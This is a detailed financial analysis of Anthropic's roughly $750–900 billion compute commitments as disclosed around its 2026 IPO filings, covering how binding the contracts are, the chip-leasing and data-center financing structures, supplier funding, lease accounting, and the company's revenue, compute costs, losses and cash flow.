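These figures describe the whole industry, and Anthropic's projects should do better than average. The planned pipeline includes proposals with no customer, no financing and no firm connection to the grid. A developer with a signed contract from Anthropic already has a customer and can use the contract to help get financing. The 35% estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much of Anthropic's capacity will arrive.

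There is more direct evidence from its suppliers:

- Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the AI chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Sean doesn't link the delay to Anthropic's order, but Anthropic's Microsoft contract was due to start in November.
- Former bitcoin-mining companies that are building data centers for Anthropic have renegotiated leases and extended delivery dates, Parekh reports. One of them, Cipher, agreed to absorb the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site for Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers for Anthropic.
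- Nscale has signed contracts for far more capacity than it is running, according to Radar Digital. Its Anthropic business is also worth many times its current revenue, so it must grow enormously to deliver.

Cipher's agreement shows that a delay or overrun doesn't always cost Anthropic money directly, since a contractor may bear the first losses. But if the losses grow large enough, a small contractor will need new terms or new financing.

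Anthropic acknowledged this risk in the draft prospectus, warning investors that some of its data center operators had limited operating histories. It turned to them partly because it wanted more capacity than the large cloud providers would supply. As a result, some of the suppliers most likely to deliver late are also those whose contracts Anthropic can leave most easily. Google and Amazon, which have long records of building data centers, have the most binding payment commitments from Anthropic.

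### How much of the total is firm?

Anthropic would owe roughly $440 billion of the Journal's $750 billion even if it used less computing power. The table sorts the draft's figures by how binding the commitments were. It assumes that all $112 billion of the unnamed cloud agreements was with SpaceX, and that SpaceX's initial periods were already in force. The parts again add up to about $760 billion because of rounding.

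| Status | Contracts | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum spending | Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $252 billion | 33% |
| Non-cancelable leases | Broadcom | about $161 billion | 21% |
| Payable until the earliest exit | SpaceX, to June 2027 | up to about $28 billion | 4% |
| Avoidable by giving notice | SpaceX, after June 2027 | about $84 billion | 11% |
| Dependent on delivery and site conditions | Nscale | about $45 billion | 6% |
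| Exit terms unclear | Lambda | up to $41 billion | 5% |
| Unsigned | Deals under negotiation | up to $150 billion | 20% |

Parekh describes the $450 billion of cloud agreements as mostly non-cancelable. That is true, though the three large minimums and the firm part of the SpaceX deal account for only about 62% of the total.

Between the September and October reports, the headline total rose from $518 billion to $750 billion, while the amount owed regardless of use, made up of contract minimums and the Broadcom leases, stayed at about $414 billion. Nearly all the increase came from a larger SpaceX maximum, the Nscale and Lambda deals, and contracts that Anthropic hadn't signed.

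By November, the minimum owed had risen to about $465 billion, or 52% of the $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment. This covers the three cloud providers (including the new minimums for Google and Microsoft), the Broadcom leases and the firm part of the SpaceX deal. The estimate is cautious, because much of the other $435 billion is probably firm too. It includes take-or-pay power agreements and long leases, which a tenant usually can't end just because it needs less space.

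The share Anthropic owes regardless of use depends on details that remain unclear, including the exit terms of the 20-year agreements, the exceptions to the Google and Amazon shortfall payments, and whether Anthropic counted the maximum amount for SpaceX. Zinner cautions that this share can't be found by adding up the amounts Anthropic disclosed, because they mix minimum payments with cancelable agreements and estimates. Even a firm minimum gives a supplier only a legal right to the money, which is worth less if Anthropic can't pay.

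## Is this capital expenditure, and who pays for the data centers?

Very little of the $750 billion is Anthropic's own capital expenditure. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. By June 30 it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Other companies buy most of the chips and build most of the data centers, largely with borrowed money, and Anthropic pays them over the following years.

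Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion was about 34 times its own capital spending. The gap described in the Business Times column therefore makes sense only if "capital spending" also includes what suppliers spend to serve Anthropic, or what Anthropic has promised to pay them.

### Why commentators still call it capex

Nscale's West Virginia campus will cost an estimated $71 billion to develop, including $47 billion for processors, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. That is capital expenditure for whoever ends up owning the campus, and Anthropic's order is a large part of the reason to build it. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a store chain that signs a 20-year lease before the mall exists. The developer uses the lease to borrow the cost of construction from a bank.

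People who call Anthropic's compute spending "capex" are right that its orders lead to spending on long-lived assets and that it can't easily reduce the bill afterwards. Economically, a five-year lease that the tenant can't cancel is close to a purchase with a five-year loan.

But calling this spending capital expenditure is misleading about when the cash is paid and who owns the chips. A company that buys $35 billion of chips has to find the money before they earn anything, whereas Anthropic rents chips and pays while it uses them. Somebody else owns the chips and takes the loss if they are worthless when the lease ends. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the capex of Amazon or Google also counts some of the same chips twice, once when the cloud provider buys them and again when Anthropic rents them.

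Anthropic expects its own capex to grow. It told investors that an increasing share of its infrastructure investment would consist of capital expenditures and other commitments, including leases.

### One chip lease from start to finish

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone financed a large set of TPUs for Anthropic. On June 4, Smalera (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1* that the two firms were still selling roughly $36 billion of debt to other lenders and that there was no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

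Bloomberg reported on June 6 that Apollo and Blackstone had completed the financing, according to a Chinese summary in 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. Three days later Broadcom (2026) announced the transaction, and Apollo (2026) quoted one of its partners calling it "the largest private financing ever executed". The final debt was $34.5 billion, because the largest portion was $1 billion smaller than the lenders were first offered.

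Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the arrangement in detail. It works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. Investors set up a special purpose vehicle, which is a company created for a single transaction. Atlas SP Partners, a part of Apollo, puts in $0.8 billion of its own money and so becomes the owner.
3. Banks, insurers and funds agree to lend the vehicle $34.5 billion.
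4. The vehicle draws the loans in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and uses the money to buy it. Epoch AI expected lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.
5. Anthropic runs the chips in data centers that Fluidstack provides, and pays rent to the vehicle.
6. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans. Any remaining value in the chips belongs to the vehicle.

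The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different levels of protection.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The average interest rate is about 6%. If Anthropic's rent repaid the whole debt in five equal annual installments at that rate, the rent would be about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in all. The actual rent could be lower if the lenders expect to recover some of their money by selling used chips, or higher because the vehicle's owner also wants a profit.

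Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $25 billion to the A lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. If the sale raised $15 billion, it would all go to the A lenders, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion. The B lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's maximum payment under the agreement is $29 billion.

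This support makes the debt cheaper. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most Broadcom's promise could be worth, because part of it reflects the fact that the A2 lenders get repaid first.

#### The second deal was larger and riskier for lenders

On October 26, the day Anthropic published its S-1, four financial firms announced another $63 billion. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the same basic structure, in which a new vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

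A week earlier, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) had reported a $60 billion package for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. This was almost certainly the same deal, given its size, its timing and Blackstone's role. The breakdown of the debt comes from a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

| | June deal | October deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
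| Financing | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt with Broadcom's support | $30 billion (87%) | about $43.5 billion (69%) |
| The rest | $4.5 billion (13%) | about $19.5 billion (31%) |
| Return on the riskier part | 8.5% interest | more than 10% in total, as offered |
| First deliveries | mid-2026 | 2027 |

Investors were willing to risk about four times as much money without Broadcom's support, but they wanted a higher return. Anthropic could still borrow very large amounts in October, though on worse terms than in June.

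Broadcom also took on more risk, since its promises on the two deals could cost it up to about $72.5 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. At the June deal's price, financing that much capacity could take nearly $700 billion.

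### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

A tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet on the day the owner hands over the equipment, which US accounting rules call the commencement date.

Chips that arrive in stages can therefore enter the balance sheet in stages. For example, Anthropic might lease one delivery of equipment worth $2 billion for $475 million a year, at 6% interest. Before delivery, the notes to the accounts would include payments of about $2.4 billion, and the balance sheet would include nothing. On delivery, a debt of $2 billion would appear on the balance sheet, then fall to about $1.65 billion after one year and $0.87 billion after three.

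Rent under these leases doesn't count as capital expenditure. It is an operating cash cost if accountants classify the contract as an operating lease, and mostly repayment of debt if they classify it as a finance lease. Anthropic could take delivery of everything in its $321.4 billion of leases by 2028 and still report modest capital expenditure. An investor who looked only at that figure would miss an enormous lease debt.

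Smalera reported that the parties intended the June deal to stay off the balance sheet. The vehicle's $34.5 billion of loans can stay off Anthropic's balance sheet as long as Anthropic doesn't control the vehicle, but Anthropic's promise to pay rent becomes a debt in its own accounts as the chips arrive.

Even when a lease is on the balance sheet, the recorded debt generally leaves out payments that vary with use or with a supplier's costs, such as the uncapped fuel bills for Anthropic's dedicated gas plants.

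### How Anthropic Direct divides the work

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic uses separate contracts instead of buying a cloud provider's finished service, but partners still do most of the physical work. According to Forlini, they obtain the land, electricity and buildings, then run the sites for Anthropic.

| What Anthropic needs | Who provides it | Length of contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and building | Developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher, through Fluidstack | Ten years at first for one of the main sites |
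| Chips | Vehicles owned by investors | Five years |
| Dedicated power | Power and data center companies | Up to 20 years |
| Daily operation | Partners such as Fluidstack | Varies |

Anthropic explained the program by saying it expects "long-term economic advantages" and wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power while competing with it in AI. Those companies could keep scarce chips for themselves, or learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

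Forlini dates the first Anthropic Direct agreements to around September 30, 2026, which is probably too late. Lenders had financed chips for Fluidstack's sites by June, and Global Data Center Hub reports that the first facility of this kind began operating in 2026. September 30 is more likely the cutoff date for Anthropic's count of its contracts.

The $125.2 billion of rent under the program's five-year leases excludes interest. If these leases cover the same chips as the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases in the September draft, the difference corresponds to an interest rate of 9% or 10%, depending on how often Anthropic pays. The June debt has a much lower average rate of 6%, so the two sets of leases may not cover exactly the same chips, or the larger total may include other charges.

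#### Who pays for the buildings

Five projects for Anthropic had raised about $15.2 billion of debt by August 2026, according to Epoch AI.

| Project | Developer | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | a Fluidstack joint venture | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
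| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 megawatts | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion |

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf borrows the money and has promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack rents each one when it is ready, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return for this support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

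The June chip deal and these five projects together raised nearly $50 billion. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced the building program in November 2025. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. The October deal supports that conclusion, but both chip deals relied heavily on Broadcom, so they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic could borrow on its own credit.

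#### Five-year chips and 20-year power

Anthropic told investors that its strategy was "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", meaning AI chips. By committing to the building first, Anthropic secures a site with power, which can take years to prepare, and puts off buying the chips, the most expensive part. The five projects carry about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt, while the June chips required up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt. Processors make up about two thirds of the estimated cost of Nscale's campus.

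Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, so it can also fill a new data center with whichever chips are best or available when the building opens.

In exchange for this flexibility, Anthropic takes on a long obligation, since the 20-year power and data center agreements last four times as long as the chip leases. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* also lists a 20-year TeraWulf lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. To keep a site in use for that long, Anthropic would have to finance three more sets of chips after the first.

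Chip lenders expect to get most of their money back within five years and can sell the chips if Anthropic defaults, while the owner of a gas plant built for one data center needs a customer for much longer and can't move the plant. Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of the grid equipment they need. This could add to Anthropic's costs where its data centers connect to the public grid.

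### What the suppliers have offered

Four suppliers have offered Anthropic money as well as computing power. According to Forlini, the largest offers are $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic while Anthropic buys up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips.

Broadcom's offer is a loan that Anthropic can use only to pay chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic never receives cash. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under an equipment lease, and Broadcom can accept a note (a written promise to pay later) instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every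 quarter. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion if left unpaid for five years.

Anthropic can draw on Google's $20 billion on request through December 2030. This is in addition to about $10 billion of shares that Google bought under a March 2026 agreement. Zinner reports that Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by June 30. Access depends on conditions in certain computing contracts and on targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. If Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering, the amount available would fall by up to $10 billion.

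Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement. It will provide the other $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial contracts. Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%, unless the investor waives its limit. Any financing that would take either investor over its limit remains an interest-free loan.

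Under a reported $35 billion contract between Anthropic and Lambda, Nvidia would hold the lease on the data center, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*. Nvidia, which also makes the chips in the data center, would then be responsible for the rent.

### Are the suppliers funding their own sales?

Critics call arrangements like these circular financing. A supplier invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. Strong sales and a growing customer can then raise the value of the supplier's stake. Critics worry that this makes demand look stronger than it would if Anthropic had to pay with money from elsewhere.

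The usual reply is that Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from outside businesses that want to use Claude. Both sides have figures in their favor.

#### How much of the bill could suppliers fund?

This table compares each supplier's recent and promised money with what Anthropic has agreed to pay it.

| Supplier | Money invested or offered in 2026 | Anthropic's commitment | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
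| Broadcom | up to $42 billion | $161.2 billion | 26% |
| Google | up to $30 billion | at least $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon | up to $20 billion | at least $110.0 billion | 18% |
| AMD | up to $5 billion | more than $20 billion | up to 25% |
| Total | up to $97 billion | about $412 billion | 24% |

Even if Anthropic drew every dollar, these suppliers would fund only about a quarter of their own sales to it. The rest would have to come from customers, other investors or lenders. (Amazon had invested $8 billion before 2026. Adding that would bring its share to about 25%.)

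The objection looks stronger over a shorter period. Up to $82 billion in financing is still on offer, more than the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes under its contracts in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic couldn't draw it all in that year, because much of it depends on milestones or on chip rent falling due. Still, supplier financing could cover a large part of the bills while the new data centers start up.

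The table also leaves out promises that cost money only if something goes wrong. Broadcom's support for the chip lenders could cost it more than its $42 billion loan offer. When lenders buy its chips under its guarantee, Broadcom gets paid straight away but keeps much of the risk that the customer will fail.

#### Where has the money come from so far?

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent about $10 billion of investors' money, net, since its founding. Its revenue from the start of 2025 to June 2026 was about $21 billion. Customers therefore paid for considerably more of its past spending than all investors combined, only some of whom are suppliers.

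Amazon and Google do handle many of the sales. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, which says that 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud platforms in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. But in most of these sales the platform is an intermediary. A business that buys Claude through Amazon is still an outside customer, even though Amazon collects the payment.

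Suppliers' purchases of Claude for their own use are closer to what critics have in mind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Claude themselves or put it in their products. A company must disclose any customer that accounts for more than 10% of its revenue, and Anthropic disclosed two for 2025, both unnamed, at 12% each. Even if both were among these three suppliers and the third fell just short of 10%, the three would have provided at most 34% of revenue. Other customers probably provided more than the remaining 66%, but these figures cover only 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

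When a customer buys through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the platform's cut, about 16 cents per dollar, as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require this method because Anthropic sets the price and provides the service.

The fees were only about $351 million in 2025, or 8% of revenue, so OpenAI's claim can't be right for that year. The same percentage of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic announced in May 2026 would be about $3.6 billion, which makes OpenAI's figure plausible for 2026. But Anthropic's profit would be the same even if OpenAI is right, because Anthropic subtracts the fees either way, and the claim doesn't show that suppliers created the demand.

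#### Loops that do exist

Some of Amazon's older lending to Anthropic is directly circular. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that didn't convert into shares because of the 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Anthropic could then report revenue without receiving new cash, because Amazon had advanced the cash years earlier. Some of the withheld money might have come from outside customers, since Amazon collects payments on Anthropic's behalf.

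Suppliers' profits also depend on Anthropic's valuation. Smalera cites a Fortune report that roughly half of Google's and Amazon's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their Anthropic stakes. These paper gains can be hard to measure. Cape Fear Advisors found a $15.7 billion difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes.

Outsiders have trouble following the money because the information is scattered across different companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. The roughly $35 billion of debt from the June chip deal appears in pieces across four other companies' filings.

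The figures support a narrower version of the objection. Suppliers' money and guarantees let Anthropic order far more capacity, far earlier, than its own credit would have allowed, but suppliers didn't create most of the demand for Claude. Their support is also least dependable when sales are weak. Google can defer part of its funding if revenue falls short of the targets, and Amazon pays only as new capacity arrives. Broadcom's notes would postpone the rent, but at 9% interest or more, Anthropic would have a larger debt to repay from weaker sales.

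## How do revenue and compute costs compare so far?

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice as much on compute and infrastructure as it earned in revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was about twice its compute costs.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than three times the total for 2025.

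| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per compute dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| First quarter of 2026 (by subtraction) | $4.7 billion | about $3.3 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | about $2.08 |
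| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | about $1.72 |

(Some of the ratios come from less rounded amounts than the table shows, so dividing the rounded figures can give a slightly different answer.)

Anthropic calls the ratio in the last column its "compute efficiency", as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains. To calculate it for the first half of 2026, take the exact amounts in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which are $16,286 million of revenue and $8,945 million of compute and infrastructure expense:

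16,286 ÷ 8,945 = 1.82

Anthropic took in $1.82 for each dollar it spent on compute, which left about $7.3 billion for everything else.

That wasn't quite enough to cover Anthropic's other costs. The company spent $3.15 billion on staff and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Its remaining operating costs were about $1.7 billion. These costs totaled $8.0 billion, leaving an operating loss of $693 million for the half. To break even, Anthropic would have needed about $1.90 of revenue per dollar of compute.

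Still, revenue has exceeded compute costs in every quarter of 2026 so far. Investors worry about the gap between today's revenue and future compute bills. The ratio doesn't measure that gap because it counts only compute that Anthropic has already received. For example, a lease signed in June 2026 for chips arriving in 2028 doesn't affect it.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger than any amount in the table. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, while its signed commitments on November 2 were $895.4 billion, spread over almost two decades. About $213.8 billion of this is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

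### Compute for customers and compute for research

If sales fell, Anthropic would automatically use less compute to serve customers but would have to decide whether to cut research. The split in spending between the two therefore matters.

For the first half of 2026, Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion and describes $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't all be compute and infrastructure costs, because Anthropic's total expense for those was only $8.9 billion.

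The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay. A company can sort the same costs by purpose, such as serving customers, research and marketing, or by type, such as compute and staff. Kahn's two figures appear to be costs by purpose, while the $8.9 billion is a cost by type.

The other published figures fit this explanation. Anthropic's compute and staff together cost $12.1 billion in the half-year, the same as Kahn's two figures combined. The match is partly luck, because some employees work in sales or administration, but it shows that researchers' pay is large enough to account for the difference.

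If this is right, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion in compute costs on serving paying customers. The rest, at least $6.5 billion (73%), went to training, experiments, the company's own use of Claude and possibly free users.

Research also accounts for most of the growth in compute expense. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which means it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Total compute expense rose by $6.6 billion over the same period, and serving customers accounted for only about $1.4 billion of that.

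Revenue rose fourteenfold in that year, far faster than the cost of serving customers. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and about 15 cents a year later. It may have found ways to produce more tokens with each chip, or customers may have moved to higher-priced models. A change in how the company classifies its costs could also explain part of the fall.

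#### What the 85% margin leaves out

A gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of providing a product. Anthropic's was about 85% in the first half of 2026:

($16.3 billion − $2.4 billion) ÷ $16.3 billion = 85%

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* also uses the 85% figure. That margin is strong evidence that Anthropic makes money, on average, on the answers it sells, although some skeptics have argued that AI companies lose money on every one. The skeptics had a better case the year before, when Anthropic's gross margin was only about 12%.

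But the gross margin leaves out the cost of training models. Subtracting all compute from revenue gives a margin of 45%, and subtracting all operating costs gives a loss of 4%. The gross margin also leaves out Amazon's and Google's platform fees, which Anthropic counts as marketing.

The 45% margin, which includes research costs, is more useful than the 85% gross margin for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because the company has to pay for its chips whether it uses them for research or to serve customers. The gross margin would be a fair guide to how much Anthropic could earn if it could stop training models and keep its customers. It probably couldn't do this for long, because customers can switch to a competitor's newer model. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on models that users disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI.

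### Why the second quarter's profit became a loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In the November 2 amendment, which Rijo quotes, the company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute used under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching program. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

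| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | up 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | up 77% |
| Donation matching | not given separately | $2.0 billion | |
| Other operating costs | $5.0 billion | $5.6 billion | up 12% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss | down $1.5 billion |

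Under the matching program, Anthropic adds to its employees' donations to charity. The resulting charge is non-cash, presumably because the company gives shares instead of money. Without this charge, Anthropic would have had a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter, instead of a loss.

Anthropic's compute bill grew faster than its revenue, which matters more for its compute commitments. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes charitable charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the fall largely to the expensive short-term compute. Adjusted profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

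The $5.0 billion is the full price of Anthropic's short-term compute. Only the premium over the long-term price was an extra cost, because Anthropic would have paid the rest under a long contract too. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the $5.0 billion as a charge that Anthropic took because demand for computing hardware was higher than it expected, which can make the whole amount look like an extra cost.

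#### A temporary shortage

The hopeful reading is that Anthropic ran short of capacity and paid high prices for compute until its own capacity was ready. The company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as data centers under Anthropic Direct, its leasing program, come online. Revenue per compute dollar should then recover, even if Anthropic's own prices and sales stay the same.

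By a rough calculation, the premium on short-term compute would explain the whole fall in revenue per compute dollar if short-term prices were about 50% higher than long-term ones. At the second quarter's $2.08 of revenue per compute dollar, Anthropic would have needed about $8.2 billion of compute to earn its third-quarter revenue. It spent $9.9 billion, or $1.7 billion more. For the premium to account for that difference, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have had to cost $3.3 billion under long contracts.

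Lower prices for Claude also explain some of the fall. Anthropic told investors that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding back the $600 million lowers the premium needed to about 40%.

Anthropic said only that the difference was significant. A premium of 40% or 50% is believable when chips are scarce. The calculation assumes that Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter, but the company began paying SpaceX in May. Any short-term compute used that quarter would raise the premium needed to explain the change.

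#### Costs catching up

The less hopeful reading is that the second quarter was unusually good and compute costs are now catching up with revenue. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about $2.3 billion more on compute than in the first, and its revenue rose by $6.8 billion, or about $3 for each extra dollar spent on compute. In the third quarter, it spent $4.3 billion more than in the second, and its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar.

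These ratios are a crude measure because compute doesn't produce revenue immediately. Some of the new capacity may have gone to training models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. There is no published breakdown of the $5.0 billion between serving customers and research.

Anthropic may also rely on short-term compute for longer than the hopeful reading suggests. At the $1.25 billion monthly fee set in May, it would have paid SpaceX $3.75 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic counts these cancelable agreements as short-term, they probably made up most of the $5.0 billion. The monthly bill would rise to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, so Anthropic's spending on this kind of compute could more than double before cheaper capacity replaces it.

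Mowshowitz, writing five days before the amendment, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Besides the unpopular models, he mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He relied on a Bloomberg report that put the adjusted margin at 11%, so the quarter turned out somewhat better than he thought.

Both readings probably explain part of the change. The operating loss is weak evidence of a lasting problem, because the donation charge was larger than the loss and other costs grew slowly. The fall in revenue per compute dollar is more worrying. If a compute shortage caused most of that fall, the ratio should rise as Anthropic replaces short-term compute with long-term capacity.

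### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, or that turns into shares when a certain event occurs. Until the notes convert, Anthropic records them as debt at their estimated current value.

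Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million through a note that converts into 10 million shares, and assume for simplicity that the note's value depends only on the share price. The shares are worth $10 each at first, so the note is worth $100 million.

| | Value of one share | Value of the note | Effect on profit | Cash paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $10 | $100 million | none | none |
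| A year later | $30 | $300 million | loss of $200 million | none |
| Two years later | $24 | $240 million | gain of $60 million | none |

The company did well in the first year, and its shares tripled in value. This raised its recorded debt for the shares it had promised the investor from $100 million to $300 million, and the $200 million increase counted as a loss. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the company stops recording gains or losses on it.

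Existing shareholders do bear a cost. The investor gets 10 million shares for $10 each when they are worth much more, and everyone else owns a smaller part of the company. But the company accepted that cost when it signed the note, because the number of shares it must hand over doesn't change when the price rises from $10 to $30.

Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's notes "de facto converted" and therefore thinks the loss means little. That is reasonable when judging whether Anthropic can pay for compute, since a lender who takes shares doesn't need to be repaid in cash.

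Franzen found another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges involving other financial instruments, which account for most of the rest of the first-half loss. Those charges, the $693 million operating loss and the $72.4 billion add up to about $81.8 billion, slightly more than the reported net loss. Interest on Anthropic's large cash holdings probably explains the difference.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the third quarter, when $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss came from changes in the value of these instruments as Anthropic's valuation rose.

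Anthropic's reported net losses from the start of 2025 through September 2026 total about $146 billion. That is more than the $141 billion it had ever raised from investors, yet it still had most of that money in the bank, so the losses can't have been mainly cash.

### How much cash Anthropic has

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, despite the operating loss. Tully subtracts $482 million of capital expenditure from this operating cash flow to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

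The operating loss included about $2.3 billion of non-cash costs, mostly stock compensation. Adding them back turns the $693 million loss into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion. Most of the remaining difference probably came from payment timing. If a supplier bills Anthropic in July for computing power used in June, the cost counts toward the first half of the year, but Anthropic pays it in the second. Similarly, when customers pay in advance, Anthropic receives the cash before it records the revenue.

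Payment timing adds the most cash while a company is growing fast, because each month's unpaid bills are larger than the previous month's. When growth slows, the benefit shrinks, and it can reverse if suppliers ask for faster payment. The $3.93 billion therefore somewhat overstates how much cash the business can produce.

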